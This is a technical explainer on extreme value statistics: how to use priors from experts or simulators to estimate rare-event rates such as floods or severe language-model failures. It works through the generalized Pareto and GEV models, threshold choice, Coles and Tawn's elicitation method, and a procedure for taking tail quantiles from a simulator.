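# Using simulators to set priors for rare-event estimates when the simulator's tail accuracy is unknown

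## Rare events, tail models and the need for a prior

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with outcomes too infrequent to count reliably, such as a flood that overtops a dam or an unacceptable chatbot answer that occurs once in ten million responses. Analysts fit a curve to the most severe outcomes they have and extend it to levels nobody has observed. The extension depends heavily on one parameter, which small samples barely constrain. Analysts therefore add outside information through a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter values they consider plausible before they look at the data.

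Traditionally an expert supplies that information, but a simulator can too. A simulator is any procedure that generates artificial outcomes meant to resemble real ones, such as running a weather model or replaying old conversations with a new language model. People mostly check simulators against common events, because those are the events they have records of, so a simulator that gets ordinary days right may still be badly wrong about the worst day in a thousand years.

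### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system runs ten million times a day, and its developers have tested it 10,000 times without a single incident. If every trial independently produces an incident with the same probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A value of p becomes hard to believe once it would make a clean test very unlikely, and the usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

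n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the largest p not ruled out is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Here it gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At ten million runs a day, a rate at that bound would still mean 3,000 incidents a day.

The bound is only an upper limit. The true rate could be just below it or a million times lower, and a record without failures cannot distinguish these cases. The number of failure-free trials needed is inversely proportional to the bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses the example of a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, from the assessment of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. By the same algebra, 99% confidence in that target requires about 46,000 consecutive failure-free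 demands.

The problem is worse with AI systems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method at OpenAI that replays real conversations with an unreleased model. They concede that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, and if no failure appears, the rule of three gives an upper bound thirty times the true rate.

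This reasoning also depends on assumptions that a test can violate without anyone noticing. It assumes that every run has the same failure probability, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls a simple approach, but real trials differ in difficulty. Test cases must also occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes as consistency with an "operational profile". Finally, the trials must be independent. If the 10,000 trials are 500 scenarios replayed 20 times each, and replays of a scenario always end the same way, the effective n is 500 and the ceiling rises to 6 in 1,000.

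Developers testing an AI system usually find failures, repair them and then want to know what they have not yet found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains a failure of a kind not seen before, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. In its basic form, the method also requires independent draws from the distribution of tasks in deployment. It treats trivial and disastrous new kinds of failure alike, so it does not show how severe failures could be.

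### Severity scores and the two standard tail models

A count of incidents leaves out near misses, which are far more numerous. To use them, an analyst gives each trial a severity score, which is higher for worse outcomes, and defines an incident as a score above a set level. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score a language model's response by its number of tokens (word fragments), which catches runaway generation, and separately by how much of the text is repetition. The tail of a score's distribution is the part that holds the rare, severe values. A tail quantile, which hydrologists call a return level, is the score that a trial exceeds with a stated small probability, such as 1 in 10,000.

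Direct sampling yields little data far into the tail. As Eshra and colleagues point out, only about Np of N independent samples exceed a level with exceedance probability p. The standard remedy is to choose a high threshold u that a fair number of samples still exceed, model how far they exceed it, and extrapolate to higher levels.

The standard model for those amounts is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). For a trial with score X above u, write Y = X − u for the excess. Then

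P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0

The scale σ stretches the curve in the units of the score. The shape parameter ξ sets how fast the tail thins:

- If ξ is negative, the tail has a finite upper limit at σ/|ξ| above the threshold, and no score beyond it is possible.
- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. Each further step of one σ cuts the probability by the same factor, about 2.7.
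- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. The probability falls only as a power of the distance, and very large scores keep a real chance.

Multiplying by p_u, the probability that a trial exceeds the threshold at all, turns this into a rate per trial. Solving for the level gives the tail quantile for a small probability p:

x_p = u + σ · [(p/p_u)^(−ξ) − 1] / ξ

A second model describes the largest value in a big block of observations, such as the highest river level of a year. This is the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), with a location μ, a scale τ and the same shape ξ:

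P(M ≤ z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/τ]^(−1/ξ) }, or exp{ −e^(−(z − μ)/τ) } when ξ = 0

The GEV and GPD models describe the same tail. For n independent trials, the probability that the worst outcome is at or below z is the single-trial probability raised to the power n. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this identity to estimate the probability that the riskiest of n deployment queries exceeds a given level. When the single-trial exceedance probability q is small, (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−nq), and substituting the GPD tail for q gives exactly the GEV form. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly extrapolates from the extreme quantiles of language models' probabilities of misbehaving.

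Both models are appealing because they can be used without knowing the distribution of the scores. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) sets out the theorems behind them. Suppose that draws are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and that the distribution of the maximum of n draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limit that is not concentrated at a single point as n grows. Then that limit must be a GEV. Under the same condition, the distribution of excesses over a threshold, suitably rescaled, approaches a GPD as the threshold rises towards the top of the original distribution.

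Each condition can fail in practice. A system whose operators update it every few weeks does not have one stable distribution. A grader's five-point severity scale fails the requirement on the maximum, because as trials accumulate, the worst result almost always gets the top grade. If the worst outcomes have a separate cause that produced none of the excesses in the sample, the fitted curve describes the wrong cause. The theorems also describe a limit, so the GPD is an approximation at any finite threshold, and Padoan and Rizzelli stress that a larger sample alone does not make the model exact.

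### Where to put the threshold

The analyst has to choose the threshold. A low one gives plenty of excesses, but some of them come from the body of the distribution, where the GPD fits poorly, and this biases the estimate. Raising the threshold makes the model more credible but eventually leaves very few excesses to fit it to.

*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan, 2016) shows the bias with artificial data from a normal distribution, for which the GPD is never exactly right. With 500 observations and the threshold at the median, the fits substantially underestimated the maximum over long horizons. Raising the threshold to the 90% quantile left only a small underestimate, but the estimates varied much more. The paper also cites a rule of thumb that an analysis should keep at least 50 excesses.

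If excesses over a threshold u follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, excesses over any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). The analyst can therefore plot the estimate of ξ against the threshold and take the lowest threshold above which it stays level. In practice, the estimate often doesn't level off. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2024), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, discuss a well-known set of 154 measurements from the River Nidd in England. The estimate of ξ for these data goes from near 0.5 at low thresholds, which implies a very heavy tail, to near −0.5 at high thresholds, which implies a hard upper limit not far above the data. Murphy and colleagues propose an automatic rule for choosing the threshold, and find that confidence intervals which treat the chosen threshold as known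 contain the true value considerably less often than their nominal confidence level.

### Why a few excesses leave the shape open

A worked example shows how much hangs on ξ. Measure severity in units of σ above the threshold. An exponential tail puts 1 in 1,000 of the excesses beyond 6.91 units, because e^(−6.91) is 0.001. Keep that level fixed and change only the shape:

| ξ | Share of excesses beyond 6.91σ | Level that 1 in 1,000 excesses passes |
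|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 8 in a million | 5.0σ |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9σ |
| 0.1 | 5.2 in 1,000 | 10.0σ |
| 0.3 | 2.4 in 100 | 23.1σ |

Between the top row and the bottom one the probability changes by a factor of about 3,000.

For the system with 10,000 clean trials, suppose that 1% of trials exceed the threshold, giving 100 excesses, and that an incident is a score more than 6.91σ above the threshold. If ξ = −0.1, the incident rate is about 8 in 100 million trials, or roughly one incident a day at ten million runs a day. If ξ = 0.3, it is about 2.4 in 10,000, or about 2,400 incidents a day. Both rates are below the rule-of-three ceiling, and even at the higher rate, the test has a 9% chance of producing no incidents.

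A sample of 100 excesses is too small to settle which shape is right. For large samples, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ (the value that makes the data most probable) is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. An estimate of 0.1 from 100 excesses therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.32, which contains every value of ξ in the table. Quadrupling the test to 40,000 trials would halve the interval's width. If anything, the formula understates the uncertainty, since Northrop and colleagues warn that large-sample results can be poor approximations when excesses are few.

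Their own data include a case of this kind, a set of 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico between 1900 and 2005, each scored by its peak significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. With the threshold at the 75% quantile, which leaves about 79 storms, the median estimate of the highest value in 10,000 years was 56.7 metres. Oceanographers who know the region put it at about 22.5 metres. The estimate was so high because the sample could not exclude large values of ξ, which produce absurdly high waves over 10,000 years, and not because of an error in the computation.

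### Priors, including the ones meant to be neutral

Bayesian statistics gives outside knowledge a formal place. The analyst starts from a prior over the unknown parameters and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under each parameter value. After rescaling so that the total is one, the product is the posterior, the distribution that describes the parameters once the real data are in:

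posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The choice of prior matters only mildly for the clean test. A prior that spreads p evenly between 0 and 1 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which matches the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, which is derived from the model by a formal rule so that the answer doesn't depend on how the parameters are written, gives about 1.9/n. Both priors can reasonably be called neutral, and their bounds differ by a factor of 1.6, which most decisions can tolerate.

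The prior has more influence in tail models because the relevant sample is only the handful of excesses. That influence fades as the sample grows, provided the prior does not rule values out altogether. *Bayesian modelling*, from the Tutorial on Statistical Computing on Extremes with R, fits a GEV distribution to yearly wind maxima under one of the default priors. The posterior median for the expected 50-year maximum is 67, with a 95% interval from 52 to 162, which extends much further toward dangerous winds than toward weaker ones.

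There is also no single neutral prior for a tail. Equal steps in ξ produce unequal steps in severity. Raising ξ from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, for example, raises the level that 1 in 1,000 excesses passes from 23 to 103 to 556 scale units. A prior that is flat in ξ is therefore strongly informative about far quantiles and gives substantial probability to extremely large values. Zhang and Shaby, in *Reference Priors for the Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, discourage the casual use of flat priors on the general ground that they can carry a lot of hidden information.

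Northrop and colleagues compared three default priors for the GPD by how well they predict:

- Jeffreys: proportional to 1/[σ(1 + ξ)√(1 + 2ξ)], for ξ above −1/2
- maximal data information (MDI), which a different rule builds from the entropy of the model's density: proportional to e^(−(1 + ξ))/σ, for ξ of at least −1
- flat: proportional to 1/σ, for any ξ

They simulated 50 years of data at ten observations a year from a known GPD tail, computed the posterior under each prior, and predicted the largest value over the next 100 to 100,000 years. Then they drew that largest value from the true model and noted where it fell in the predicted distribution. Over 10,000 repetitions, a well-calibrated method should have about a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of its predicted distribution. Treating the maximum likelihood estimate as the true value put far too many outcomes at both extremes.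 The Bayesian predictions did much better, but their errors depended on the prior. In the heavy-tailed case, the large values predicted under the flat prior tended to be too large, those under the MDI prior too small, and those under the Jeffreys prior smaller still. The researchers settled on a softened version of the MDI prior as a compromise, without claiming it was optimal.

Those departures were fairly small, in samples with roughly 50 to 250 excesses. With fewer excesses, the choice of prior largely determines the posterior. The Gulf of Mexico record has 16 excesses at the 95% threshold. Under the softened MDI prior, the posterior probability was 20% that ξ exceeds 1/2 and 5% that it exceeds 1, where the tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite. The prior probability that ξ exceeds 1/2 was 41%. Northrop and colleagues then tried a prior centred on zero that lowered this probability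 to 10%, after asking oceanographers what was credible and deliberately leaving a wide margin. With a threshold at the 65% quantile, and about 110 storms above it, the new prior hardly changed the posterior for ξ. With 16 storms, it removed the absurdly large waves, but the posterior was only slightly narrower than the prior, so the result mostly reflected the prior.

The case for an informative prior is strong when excesses are few, but such a prior can reduce error and still understate the uncertainty that remains. Zhang and Shaby simulated 1,000 samples of 50 yearly maxima with a true ξ of 0.15 and compared several default priors with one that hydrologists recommend, which confines ξ to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and favours the middle of it. The hydrological prior halved the typical error in the 100-year level, from about 3.1 to 1.5. It also made the estimates too low, and its 95% intervals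 contained the true level only 85.5% of the time, against about 94% under the defaults. Any source of outside information carries the same risk of overconfidence, whether it is an expert who states a few tail quantiles or a simulator that generates them.

### Sampling error and simulator tail error

A simulator looks like an escape from scarcity, because it can run as often as the budget allows. Let p_real be the true probability of an incident, p_sim the probability inside the simulator, and p̂ the share of incidents in m simulated runs. Then

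p̂ − p_real = (p̂ − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real)

The first bracket is sampling error, which comes from running a finite number of trials. More runs reduce it. For a rare event, its typical size relative to p_sim is about 1/√(m · p_sim), so a billion runs of an event with a p_sim of one in a million give a typical error of about 3%. The second bracket is simulator tail error, the difference between the simulator's true tail and the real one. It does not depend on m, so more runs do not reduce it.

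More efficient sampling does not reduce this problem either. Eshra and colleagues steer their prompts step by step towards worse responses and report usable probabilities of severe behaviour from as few as 200 evaluations, which greatly reduces sampling error. They also state that these probabilities hold under an artificial distribution of prompts and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

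Williams and colleagues isolated part of the non-sampling error for a released model, GPT-5.4. They used the same model to replay conversations from its own deployment, so that the model and the source of the conversations both matched live traffic, and then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the replays and in live traffic. Substantial gaps remained, and they made up most of the error in the categories with the worst forecasts. The gaps arose because the replay environment differed from the live one in its tools and sampling pipeline, among other things, so running more replays would not have closed them.

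The wave data call for similar caution because they also come from a simulator. They are hindcasts, reconstructions of past seas by physical models that oceanographers calibrate to observations. Northrop and colleagues cite 18.33 metres as the largest significant wave height that any hindcast had generated and 20.63 metres as the largest ever measured. The gap suggests that hindcasts may understate the largest waves, which would worry the designer of an oil platform, but two records are weak evidence because they may come from different storms or even different oceans.

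The distinction matters most when the simulator supplies the prior. If the prior's width reflects only sampling error, each batch of runs narrows it further, until the few real excesses can no longer shift the estimate. If the simulator's tail is wrong, the posterior will then be narrow and centered near the wrong value.

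## How a prior is built from stated quantiles

Statisticians developed the methods for turning human experts' tail quantiles into a prior. The same mathematics applies when the quantiles come from a simulator, and the experts' track record is the natural standard for judging the simulator.

### Why experts state levels and not ξ

Some analysts put a prior directly on ξ. For extreme sea levels, England's Environment Agency chose a normal distribution with mean 0.0119 and standard deviation 0.0343, based on estimates from individual sites. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) reports that adding this prior to a model for Sheerness, in the Thames Estuary, narrowed the 95% interval for the 10,000-year sea level by 2.5 metres.

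That prior summarises many fitted records. An expert without such a collection would have to judge ξ from experience, and *A hierarchical Bayesian non-asymptotic extreme value model for spatial data* (2022) notes that ξ is difficult to interpret physically. Physics sometimes determines the sign of ξ. In *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes*, Colman (2024) recalls an earlier study of waves at a site 135 metres deep, where the initial 95% range for the 1,000-year significant wave height extended beyond 40 metres. He and his co-author then ruled out positive values of ξ, which allow waves of unlimited height, and the implausible forecasts disappeared. But a rule of this kind establishes that a limit exists without specifying its value.

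Experts have views about observable quantities, such as how high a river might rise. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical-trial research, reports a general consensus that experts should judge only such quantities. But statements about them often constrain the underlying parameters only weakly, according to *elicito* (2025), which presents a software package for building priors. Despite this, most methods fit a standard distribution to a handful of quantiles or probabilities stated by experts, which *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) still describes as standard practice.

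### Coles and Tawn's prior

*A Bayesian Analysis of Extreme Rainfall Data* (Coles and Tawn, 1996) analyses daily rainfall from a single gauge in south-west England between 1932 and 1988. The study's expert, the hydrologist Duncan Reed, considered the region's climate and the site's altitude and average rainfall. He did not consult the gauge's own record, as doing so would have counted the same data twice.

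Besides the difficulty of judging ξ, Coles and Tawn had a technical reason to avoid separate priors on the GEV parameters. Raising either the scale or the shape makes the tail heavier, so anyone with a firm view of the 1,000-year rainfall must believe that a larger scale goes with a smaller shape. Independent priors would ignore that link. Their method builds it in:

1. Choose three exceedance probabilities for the wettest day of a year. They used p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.01 and p₃ = 0.001. The matching levels q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the 10-year, 100-year and 1,000-year return levels.
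2. Replace the three levels with the first level and two increases: d₁ = q₁, d₂ = q₂ − q₁ and d₃ = q₃ − q₂. The levels have to rise in order, so beliefs about them can't be independent, whereas the increases only have to be positive. (If the lowest possible value isn't zero, subtract it from q₁ first.)
3. Ask the expert for a median and a 90% quantile for each of d₁, d₂ and d₃. These percentages express the expert's doubt, while p₁, p₂ and p₃ describe the rain.
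4. Fit a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve on the positive numbers, to each pair of answers, and treat the three distributions as independent.
5. Convert the result into a prior on the GEV's location μ, scale τ and shape ξ.

The last step uses the formula for a GEV quantile. With x_i = −ln(1 − p_i),

q_i = μ + τ · a_i, where a_i = (x_i^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ

Three levels determine three parameters, so each possible set of levels corresponds to exactly one GEV. But a density is probability per unit of volume, and the conversion stretches some regions more than others. A small box of parameter values around (μ, τ, ξ) becomes a box of levels |J| times as large, where J is the Jacobian, the determinant of the derivatives of the levels with respect to the parameters. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the three gamma densities, the prior is

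π(μ, τ, ξ) = g₁(q₁) · g₂(q₂ − q₁) · g₃(q₃ − q₂) · |J|

The derivative of q_i is 1 with respect to μ, a_i with respect to τ, and τ · b_i with respect to ξ, where b_i is the derivative of a_i. Therefore

J = τ · [(a₂ − a₁)(b₃ − b₁) − (a₃ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁)]

Omitting this factor gives a prior that the expert never stated. An analyst can also sample from the correct prior without the formula, by drawing d₁, d₂ and d₃ from their gamma distributions, taking running sums to get three levels, and solving for the GEV that has those levels. Each repetition gives a parameter triple that is a draw from π.

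According to their abstract, the 95% interval for the 100-year rainfall was about half as wide as the one from the data alone. Colman reran the analysis on an almost identical record, with 86 observations above a threshold of 40 mm. The table lists Reed's answers next to Colman's results. The prior standard deviations follow from the gamma distributions that Colman fitted to those answers.

| | Reed's median | Reed's 90% quantile | Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
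|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year level | 59 mm | 72 mm | 9 mm | 69 mm | 3 mm |
| Increase to the 100-year level | 43 mm | 70 mm | 19 mm | 50 mm | 5 mm |
| Increase to the 1,000-year level | 100 mm | 120 mm | 15 mm | 97 mm | 14 mm |

The data corrected Reed's 10-year level upwards and greatly reduced the uncertainty in the first two rows, but barely changed the last. Anyone who uses the posterior for the 1,000-year rainfall is relying mainly on Reed for the final 100 mm.

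His answers also had a large effect on the shape parameter ξ. Its posterior mean was 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.034, whereas the large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.14 for the 86 excesses alone. Once the data have fixed the lower levels, a statement about the 1,000-year level restricts ξ to a narrow range, so a wrong statement about that level would badly distort the estimates.

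Reed also gave figures for the 30-, 300- and 3,000-year levels, which Coles and Tawn kept as a check. The prior reproduced the first two closely. For the 3,000-year level, its median was 351 mm, compared with Reed's 260 mm. Reed attributed the gap to his doubts about extrapolating that far with the GEV. He later told Colman that he would not trust an analysis of one site beyond roughly twice the length of its record.

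Much of the gap may arise simply because the published gamma distribution for the last increase has its mean at Reed's 90% quantile instead of near his median. The distribution has shape 47.0 and rate 0.39, which gives a mean of about 120 mm. An example by Ribatet for the statistical language R uses nearly the same parameters, so a misprint in the thesis is an unlikely cause. Colman's own fit has a rate of 0.46 and a mean of about 101 mm. It lowers the implied 3,000-year median to 296 mm, which removes more than half of the disagreement.

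Colman also objects that the one-to-one conversion can use only three pairs of answers, so half of Reed's answers never entered the prior, and choosing a different half would have changed the result. Another objection is that judging an increase without first judging the two levels seems hard. The last is that the gamma distribution is a reasonable but arbitrary choice, and the original analysis did not examine its effect.

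### What the spacing of three levels says about ξ

For the GPD, the link between stated levels and shape is simple enough to work out by hand. Take the GPD's tail quantiles x_p for three exceedance probabilities, p, p/10 and p/100, and subtract neighbours (p_u is again the probability of exceeding the threshold):

x_(p/10) − x_p = (σ/ξ) · (p/p_u)^(−ξ) · (10^ξ − 1)

x_(p/100) − x_(p/10) = (σ/ξ) · (p/p_u)^(−ξ) · 10^ξ · (10^ξ − 1)

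Dividing the second line by the first cancels everything except 10^ξ. So when each exceedance probability is a tenth of the one before,

(second difference) / (first difference) = 10^ξ

and ξ is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. The threshold, the scale and even p itself drop out. If ξ is zero, both differences equal σ · ln 10 and the ratio is 1.

Suppose an expert says that 1 in 100 trials exceeds a severity of 20, 1 in 1,000 exceeds 35 and 1 in 10,000 exceeds 65. The differences between successive levels are 15 and 30, so their ratio is 2 and ξ = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. The next difference must then be 60, which puts the 1-in-100,000 level at 125. Because ξ is positive, the three stated levels imply a heavy tail, even though the expert never mentioned one.

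Small changes in the answers matter. The next table keeps 20 and 35 and varies only the third level.

| Stated 1-in-10,000 level | Ratio of differences | ξ | Implied 1-in-100,000 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 46 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 102 |
| 65 | 2 | 0.30 | 125 |
| 70 | 2.33 | 0.37 | 152 |

Moving the top level by 5 changes ξ by 0.07 or 0.08. An error in the middle level has a larger effect because it increases one difference between levels and decreases the other. If the expert says 33 instead of 35, ξ rises to 0.39, and if the expert says 37, it falls to 0.22. Reaching a standard error of 0.07 from data alone would take about 340 excesses, so an expert who knew the three levels to within a few per cent would provide as much information as a very large test.

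Some errors in the stated levels don't change ξ. If every level is 20% too low, the levels become 16, 28 and 52 and the differences become 12 and 24, so the ratio is still 2. Adding the same amount to each level doesn't change the ratio either. The estimated levels are still wrong in both cases. An error that grows or shrinks along the tail, as a proportion of the true level, generally does change ξ.

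The identity also holds almost exactly for the GEV, because −ln(1 − p) is close to p for small p. Reed's medians of 43 and 100 mm have a ratio of 2.3, which implies a ξ of about 0.37. If the second median were 120 mm, ξ would be 0.45.

### Other ways to build the prior

Gaioni, Dey and Ruggeri (2010), in *Bayesian modeling of flash floods using generalized extreme value distribution with prior elicitation*, let the expert state more than three quantiles. Each set of three gives one solution for the GEV parameters. The analyst treats these solutions as a sample from the prior and fits a normal distribution for μ, the logarithm of the scale, and ξ, using the sample's means and covariances. The expert sees the resulting curve and can revise the answers.

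Gaioni and colleagues tried this on the height of the Sabine River in Texas, with nine quantiles and therefore 84 solutions. The fitted model predicted that the river would be above flood stage 10.9% of the time, and a model based on the normal distribution predicted 2.6%. In later data, the figure was 8.0%. But they took the quantiles from the river's historical data instead of from an expert, and an event that happens 8% of the time isn't rare.

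The prior's width also fails to reflect how unsure the expert is, because the 84 solutions differ only to the extent that no single GEV fits all nine quantiles. An expert whose nine guesses happened to lie exactly on one GEV curve would get a prior with no width, however unsure the expert felt. In the Sabine case, by contrast, the prior for ξ had a mean of 2.11, based on quantiles that ran from the 1% point to the 99% point and were mostly outside the tail. With ξ at that value, the tail is so heavy that the river's average height would be infinite.

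The analyst can instead fix the levels and ask how likely each one is. Crowder (1992), in *Bayesian Priors Based on a Parameter Transformation Using the Distribution Function*, proposed this for clients unfamiliar with statistical models. In this method, a prior on the probability of falling below a chosen reference value determines the prior on the parameters.

*Informative GEV prior on a probability scale*, the documentation of a function in the R package revdbayes, applies the idea to three fixed levels. These levels divide the scale into four intervals. Following Northrop and colleagues, the function can give the probabilities of landing in each interval a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for proportions that add up to one. Converting the prior to μ, τ and ξ again needs a Jacobian, which now also contains the GEV density at each of the three levels.

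Four numbers, α₁ to α₄, specify this prior. Dividing each by their sum gives its expected share, and the sum sets the confidence, much like a count of imaginary observations. If the earlier levels of 20, 35 and 65 have yearly exceedance probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the expected shares are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. With a sum of 1,000, the α values are 900, 90, 9 and 1. The probability of exceeding 20 is then 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the probability of exceeding 65 is 0.001 with a standard deviation of about 0.001. These standard deviations are sensible if the knowledge came from counting 1,000 cases. Coles and Tawn's prior uses six numbers, so the degree of doubt can be set separately for each step up the tail. The older R package evdbayes offers both priors, along with a normal prior placed directly on the parameters, according to the *prior*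 page of its documentation.

Bousquet and Keller (2018), in *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, construct a prior that is (for part of the parameter vector, approximately) the posterior from starting with a default prior and observing m imaginary data points. The number m measures the strength of the prior, so a prior with m = 5 for yearly maxima counts for about as much as five years of records.

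Bousquet and Keller's example is yearly maximum daily rainfall at a station in Corsica. An expert, extrapolating from a nearby station, gave quartiles of 75, 100 and 150 mm. For each m, they searched for the statistics of an imaginary sample that would make the prior's predictions match those quartiles. They treated the quartiles as predictions of next year's rainfall that already included all the expert's uncertainty, because they argued that experts have no knowledge of parameters, even implicitly. Each of Reed's answers instead separates a level from his doubt about it.

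The 29 years of real data agree moderately well with the Corsican expert. Eight annual maxima exceeded 150 mm, where about seven would be expected, but 18 exceeded the stated median of 100 mm, where 14 or 15 would be expected. The prior matched the expert's quartiles nearly as well with m = 15 as with m = 1, so the quartiles don't indicate how strong the prior should be. Bousquet and Keller used a separate rule to set m to 5 for both the heavy-tailed and the bounded model, which makes the priors of competing models comparable. The quartiles also contain little information about the tail, since even the highest is exceeded in about one year in four.

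### How well experts judge extremes

Colman groups the difficulties under three headings, the first of which is mental shortcuts. People judge by the cases that come most easily to mind, by resemblance to other events, or by adjusting too little from a starting figure, even one they know is irrelevant. Very experienced people may avoid these errors within their own field, but a hydrologist's expertise in rainfall does not extend to judging probabilities about it. The clinical-trial review adds that some experts believe they must give symmetric answers because their statistical training relied so heavily on the normal distribution.

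The next step is to build a whole distribution from a few answers. Reed gave twelve numbers, and the prior used six of them. Asking for more soon becomes counterproductive, because experts get tired and start anchoring on their earlier answers.

Colman's last heading is calibration, or how well stated probabilities match what happens. An analyst can test calibration with questions whose answers are already known, but nobody has such answers for the 1,000-year flood.

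Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, ran such a test for the river Meuse. Seven experts estimated the flow that each of ten tributaries exceeds once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each. They had maps, rainfall statistics and catchment data, but not the measured flows. The researchers could estimate the 10-year flows reliably from records and used them to score the experts.

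The score is the product of two parts. The first is the p-value from a test of whether 5% of the true values fall below the lowest stated quantile, 45% in each of the two ranges between quantiles, and 5% above the highest. The second increases as the expert's ranges get narrower. Only two of the seven experts had a p-value above 0.05, and the lowest was about 2 in 100 million. Most experts guessed too low, with most of the measured flows above their 95% quantiles. The two best experts together received over 98% of the total weight.

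Rongen and colleagues then fitted GEV distributions to each tributary in three ways and combined them to estimate flows at Borgharen, near the Dutch border. With measurements alone, the results were suitable for common floods, but the 95% interval for the 1,000-year flow ran from 4,000 to around 9,000 cubic metres per second. With expert estimates alone, the uncertainty was large even for floods within the observed range. Two stated levels can't determine three GEV parameters, so this fit also needed a prior that confined ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers consider the results most plausible when measurements are combined with the weighted expert estimates.

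No one knows the true 1,000-year flow, so the combined estimate can only be called plausible. It came close to the estimate from GRADE, the simulator behind the Dutch dike assessments, but the experts already knew GRADE's results, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. None of the summer flows in GRADE's 50,000 simulated years exceeded the flood of July 2021. The experts gave their estimates a year after that flood, and Rongen and colleagues think it probably influenced them.

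The weights depend on the assumption that skill at estimating 10-year flows carries over to 1,000-year flows, which the researchers call one of the most crucial in the method. The two best experts' estimates give some reason to doubt it. One put the 1,000-year flow at exactly twice the 10-year flow on every tributary, while the other's ratios ranged from 1.6 to 7.0. Both had passed the test on 10-year flows, so their results could not be used to tell which of them was right about 1,000-year flows.

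### What a simulator would have to improve on

A simulator can produce far more levels than an expert can, as many as the analyst wants, and fatigue and anchoring on previous answers don't affect its output. It could also be more accurate on average at common levels than the Meuse experts, five of whom failed at the 10-year flow.

The two best experts' disagreement shows that accuracy at common levels is not enough. To improve on them, a simulator must get the growth of the spacings right at levels where there are no records to check it against. The prior also needs a credible width. Reed gave a 90% quantile with every median, and those quantiles, even if rough, expressed his doubt about his own judgement. Repeated simulator runs measure only sampling error, so the analyst has to get the rest of the prior's width from another source.

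## Taking the quantiles from a simulator

A simulator can supply the three levels instead of Reed, and the analyst can then convert them into a prior on the tail parameters with Coles and Tawn's method, unchanged. The main difference is how the analyst sets the prior's spread.

### The procedure

For incidents measured per trial, an analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Define a severity score that the same code can compute from simulated and real outcomes. If people grade the real outcomes and a program grades the simulated ones, a difference between the graders will look like a difference between the tails.
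2. Draw the simulator's inputs from the distribution that the real system faces, for example by sampling logged requests at random. Analysts who deliberately oversample hard cases to save runs have to reweight the results.
3. Run the simulator m times and sort the scores. Pick three exceedance probabilities, each a tenth of the one before, and make sure that about 100 simulated scores still lie above the highest level. A million runs allow 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.
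4. Calculate the sampling error of each level.
5. Take the first level and the two increases as the centres of three gamma distributions. For each one's variance, add the sampling variance to an allowance for simulator tail error. A gamma distribution with mean a and standard deviation s has shape a²/s² and rate a/s².
6. Draw from the three distributions many times, add up the increases to get three levels, and solve for p_u, σ and ξ at the threshold u chosen for the real data. Discard any draw that has no solution.
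7. Weight each draw by the likelihood of the real data. If k of n real trials exceed u, by amounts y₁ to y_k, the likelihood is

p_u^k · (1 − p_u)^(n−k) · ∏ (1/σ)(1 + ξy_i/σ)^(−1−1/ξ)

The weighted draws represent the posterior, and the analyst can calculate any incident rate or tail quantile from them.

The real data in the last step must not have been used to build or tune the simulator, just as the gauge's record was new to Reed. A developer who tuned the simulator on last year's incidents can't count those incidents again as evidence.

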